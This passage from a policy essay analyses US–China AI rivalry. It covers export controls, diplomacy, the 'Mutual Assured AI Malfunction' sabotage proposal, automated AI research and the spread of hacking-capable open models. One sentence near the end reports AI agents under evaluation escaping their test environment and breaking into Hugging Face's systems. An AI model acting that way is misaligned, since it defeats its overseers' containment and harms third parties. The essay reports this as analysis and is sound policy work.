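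A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends license requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might end up in China, though buyers headquartered in the US can qualify for an exemption in those countries. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

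Toner's test suggests that the first part of the rule could work, because a Chinese developer who can no longer rent the best Nvidia chips abroad has to use Chinese chips or get by with less computing power.

The part about the five countries is closer to what Toner warned against in 2019. A Brazilian or Thai company with no connection to China now faces a licensing process that a nearby American competitor may avoid. The company can't easily get equivalent chips elsewhere, so the control may remain effective, but ordinary businesses will bear much of the burden.

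### Talks with Beijing

The nuclear comparison also suggests negotiation, a less hostile approach than secrecy, since the United States and the Soviet Union held talks over their weapons for decades. When Wiblin asked in 2025 why Washington and Beijing weren't negotiating more over AI, Toner said the two governments were "barely talking at all", on AI or much else. She put a good share of the blame on China, saying it knew that the Americans were usually keener to talk and used its participation as a bargaining chip.

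American diplomats had also become skeptical. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies, but Toner said the consensus was that the theft resumed within months. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent specialists in dealing with Americans. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise blames the lack of progress there on mismatched delegations. It recommends sending both senior officials and experts, and keeping export controls out of the discussion.

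By the autumn of 2026, the United States and China were no longer "barely talking". Donald Trump and Xi had discussed AI at a summit in May, and in September the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the governments agreed to set up an incident channel and hold another round of talks in November, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel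 for Advanced Models* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Afterward, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. They remained far apart on other issues, including global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). AI chips and export controls also remained in dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

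The United States was tightening its chip controls and negotiating in the same week, which suggests that restricting chips need not end diplomacy. The promise about military operations is hard to verify, as the 2015 promise was, because neither government can easily see whether a human made a decision inside the other's armed forces. The incident channel commits them to less. It resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and each side will at least know whether the other uses it.

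## Whether more capable AI brings back the nuclear comparison

In testimony in 2019, Toner doubted that AI would have an inflection point after which it would be too late to respond. People who expect far more capable AI often disagree. Some think self-improving AI would let one country overpower all the others, much as the United States might have done while it alone had the atomic bomb. Others worry more about terrorists and criminals, and want governments to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Toner replied to both arguments in 2025.

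### The argument for a finish line

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the comparison with electricity a useful entry point but say it fails to convey how much AI matters for national security. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is the former technology executive who predicted in 2017 that China would soon catch up in AI. When the paper was published, Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

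Their argument has four premises. The first is that AI systems will do AI research without human help. They imagine one that works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, copied 10,000 times. The second is that the improvements build on one another. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year, and if progress didn't level off, the result could be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The third is that superintelligence would bring military dominance. It might locate every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make missile defense reliable, so that a rival could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons. The fourth is that the lead lasts long enough for the winner to use it. If any of these premises is false, leading may still be very valuable, but there is no point at which one side has won.

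The commission that Toner addressed in 2019 has since suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, modeled on the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues do not conclude that the United States should race. They think China would spot such a project by satellite and sabotage it before it succeeded, because an American superintelligence would threaten China whether or not the Americans kept control of it. They expect the United States would do the same to a Chinese project.

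They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. The sabotage could include corrupting a model's training data, launching cyberattacks on cooling systems and, at the extreme, firing missiles at data centers. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks data centers that only run services such as chatbots.

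MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. In the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, and a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM a government would have to strike first, against a research project, based on its own guess about how close the project was to success. That would be difficult to guess because, as Toner said in 2019, AI is hard to count. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite a closer precedent. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, but it held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

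### Whether the United States and China are racing

Toner replied in the 80,000 Hours interview of September 2025. "I'm perfectly happy to say that we're competing with China on AI," she told Wiblin. But she understands a race to have a finish line, where whoever crosses first wins and crossing second is useless. She accepted that self-improving AI could create such a line, which is more than she had granted in 2019, but she didn't think it was at all clear that this would happen. AI might instead keep improving and spread to more uses, in which case the two countries would go on competing without either winning for good.

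She objected mainly to people's certainty. If officials are sure that the winner takes everything, they will accept risks that would otherwise look foolish.

It was also unclear whether China's leaders thought they were in this race. Toner saw no evidence that they were pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as determinedly as the leading American companies or the Chinese company DeepSeek. AGI usually means AI that matches humans at most tasks, but the Chinese term for it also covers the more ordinary idea of general-purpose AI, which makes Chinese documents hard to interpret on this point. By then, Schmidt himself had written an op-ed that, in Toner's summary, criticized the United States for focusing on AGI and praised China for focusing on applications.

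Wiblin also asked whether the United States was on track to stop China from stealing its best models at the last minute, and Toner said, "No." Keeping a sophisticated government out of any computer system is extremely hard. She thought the best hope was that China would see so little difference between the best secret models and the best open ones that it wouldn't bother to steal the secret ones. She still wanted better security, partly to keep models from North Korea, terrorist groups and disaffected young people.

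If China can steal the winning model, coming first is worth less, and there is less reason to take dangerous shortcuts. Toner cautioned that this doesn't settle the matter, because a thief also needs computing power. She mentioned *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which China steals a leading model but makes slower progress with it because China has fewer chips. Theft was a problem with nuclear weapons too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers needed four more years and a supply of plutonium before they could test their own. A country that already had enough chips, however, could run a stolen model almost at once.

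Others doubt the premise about military dominance. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed it on another episode of 80,000 Hours, *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*. Andrew Lohn, a colleague of Toner's, goes further in a September 2026 report listed on CSET's *CyberAI* page, arguing that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless a country knows how it will turn better AI into an advantage.

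### AI that does AI research

The premise that AI can do AI research looks much stronger than it did in 2019. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop CSET held in July 2025 for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. The companies were already using their best models, often before public release, to help build the next ones. One employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

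Stronger evidence had emerged by the summer of 2026. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 468* that Locus, an AI research system from the startup Intology, had scored 44.7 percent on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI can improve an existing open-weight model. Locus also beat the human baseline when given a huge amount of computing power. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying the companies were close to fully automating AI research. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this work through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined the letter and found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation. It treated how much faster AI would then improve as a separate question.

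The CSET workshop had reached no consensus on that question. Some participants expected each improvement to speed up the next until AI far surpassed humans. Others expected the returns to shrink and progress to level off. AI might also automate coding and experiments but leave people to choose research directions, in which case the human part of the work would limit how fast research could go. Or human researchers might keep finding new kinds of work that AI couldn't yet do.

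New evidence may not end this disagreement, because each side can explain away what it doesn't expect. People who expect fast progress blame a model's failure at a simple task on the software around it, which engineers can soon fix. If a model masters a task, people who expect a plateau reply that the task was unusually easy to describe and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. They also described a gap between automating AI research and changing the rest of the world. An AI system that excels at designing AI might still need data and slow physical experiments before it could do much in manufacturing or biology, and the same would presumably be true of weapons.

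Automated research would also make chips more important, since a company with more of them could run more automated researchers at once. This weakens the argument from theft. China might steal a model and still fall behind, because the Americans, with more chips, could improve their copy faster.

Toner's uncertainty is still justified, but it has become harder to base a policy on. If nobody can tell in advance whether there is a finish line, ignoring the possibility is a gamble, just as racing is. But a government can believe there is a finish line and still choose not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility very seriously, yet they oppose an American sprint because they expect it to end in sabotage or in losing control of the AI. They disagree with Toner about what AI resembles, but both give officials reasons not to take reckless risks to be first.

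### Why dangerous abilities get cheaper

Nonproliferation, which means stopping a dangerous technology from spreading to more actors, doesn't depend on a finish line. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips as they do enriched uranium, and companies to guard their trained models and build in safeguards against misuse. These measures are meant to keep AI that could help with catastrophic attacks away from terrorists and rogue states.

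In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Toner accepted most of the reasoning behind this. She agreed that advanced AI could make it much easier to release a new biological weapon or hack critical infrastructure, that some people would try, and that society was not ready. But she thought a strict nonproliferation regime meant to last indefinitely would fail and would damage people's freedom.

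Her argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier, meaning the most advanced AI systems at any given time, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Frontier systems cost more to build every year, so only a few companies can afford them and governments know whom to watch. Reaching a fixed capability may be extremely expensive at first, but the cost then falls quickly. If it cost $100 million in the first year and fell by two-thirds every year after that, it would cost about $1.2 million four years later, which thousands of companies and some criminal gangs could pay. These numbers are invented, but Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

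Terrorists need a model that is good enough for the attack they have in mind, not the best one in the world, so preventing misuse means guarding against a fixed level of capability.

Toner imagined a world in which a small nuclear bomb needed less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and the few plants able to enrich it. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. She thinks AI develops this way, although nuclear technology has not.

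Toner proposed that governments and companies strengthen their defenses during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between foreseeing a dangerous AI capability and its becoming widely available. Some supporters of open-source AI conclude instead that governments should simply let dangerous abilities spread. Defenses could include helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner offered these only as illustrations, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

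Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of their most advanced models, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting what is coming. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. If the buffer usually lasts a couple of years, much of this one had passed by December 2026.

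Toner acknowledged that adapting over time could fail. She didn't "particularly like our chances" if several dangers arrived at once during very fast progress. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limited her argument to misuse by people, and was less confident that adapting would work against AI that escaped human control, since nobody has experience with machines more capable than humans.

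It also isn't an argument against policies aimed at the frontier. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many organizations can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips used to train a leading model. Toner suspected that many supporters of nonproliferation were really worried about losing control of AI, and talked about terrorists because it sounded more respectable.

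### The case against a nuclear framework

Two months later, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn rejected the nuclear framework more broadly in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Like Toner in 2019, they stressed AI's many uses, and they added that it has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

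Horowitz and Kahn's most distinctive point is that an outdated AI model does not transform a country's position, whereas even a crude, outdated nuclear weapon does, which is why Israel and the United States had just bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception, since it could give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

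This argument works well for rivalry between countries but less well for terrorism. A model three years behind the best may be of little use to an air force but still help someone attack a hospital. Horowitz and Kahn doubted whether AI gave unskilled people the knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction, whereas Toner assumed the danger was real.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued against relying on better defenses, on the grounds that attackers have the advantage in both biology and infrastructure. A cure takes much longer to develop than a virus takes to spread, and the software that runs power and water systems can go years or decades without a security update, sometimes because the company that wrote it no longer exists. A buffer of several months is too short to help much if a water plant needs ten years to replace its software.

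That is a real weakness in Toner's proposal, but slow defenders also make nonproliferation worse, because the regime would have to hold for the same ten years while the dangerous ability kept getting cheaper. Toner's uranium example describes this problem.

### From Mythos to Kimi

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Under Project Glasswing, selected organizations could use the model to secure their own software. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 21* described this as a head start for defenders. The approach is close to what Toner had recommended a year earlier. The model also showed how hard the forecasting can be. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged that its ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend.

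On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights, or trained parameters, of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous version, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

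Almost seven months passed between the two events, but that is the length of the buffer only if the two models are equally good at hacking. Comparing their scores on the same test would show whether they are. The closest available comparison comes from ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine to measure how far a model can get in turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent when American and British government institutes tested it in July, according to CAISI, the American institute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading US models averaged 76.2 percent.

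Kimi K3's 32 percent is so close to the 33 percent in Moonshot's comparison that Moonshot may well have used ExploitBench too. If it did, anyone could download a model in November that beat the leading American models' July average, which is a lag of about four months. But we can't tell from an average how well Mythos Preview did. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview, the buffer counted from April was at most seven months; otherwise, the buffer for Mythos's abilities had not yet ended in November.

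A buffer also ends less suddenly than a release date suggests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, far too large for a laptop, so most attackers would have to rent powerful machines to run it. But people who download a model can train it further, and some may try to restore the skills that Moonshot removed.

Open developers have held back model weights over concerns about hacking, but only briefly. Toner had suggested waiting six, 12 or 18 months before opening the most advanced models. Moonshot published its weights less than two weeks after launching the model. In August another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Delays were longer in earlier years, apparently more because open developers were behind than because they were cautious.

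The same article reports that a few weeks before GLM-5.3 came out, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Toner's proposal was not meant to cover this kind of incident, which happened without a terrorist or criminal having to obtain a model.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The rise began before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the release can't have started it. Because some attackers were buying access to models they couldn't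 download, keeping weights secret would not have stopped them.

The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports Toner's emphasis on defenses and suggests that defenders had left part of their buffer unused, since the necessary measures were already familiar. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) had warned in June that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors might divert money and political attention from this defensive work.

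Toner had expected this sort of trouble. In the 2019 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, she agreed that AI would probably become a serious concern in cybersecurity before it did on the battlefield. Software improves faster than hardware, and a hacking system can practice against a simulated network and learn quickly from its mistakes, while an army may need years to buy a new tank. She was right about cybersecurity, but the order is more doubtful, because Ukrainian forces were using AI to guide drones to their targets well before the attacks of autumn 2026.

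She was less prepared for the form AI hacking took. The offensive cyber tools she had in mind in 2019 were easier to keep secret because they had no civilian uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a general model that companies can use for ordinary programming, and anyone who downloads it also gets its hacking ability.
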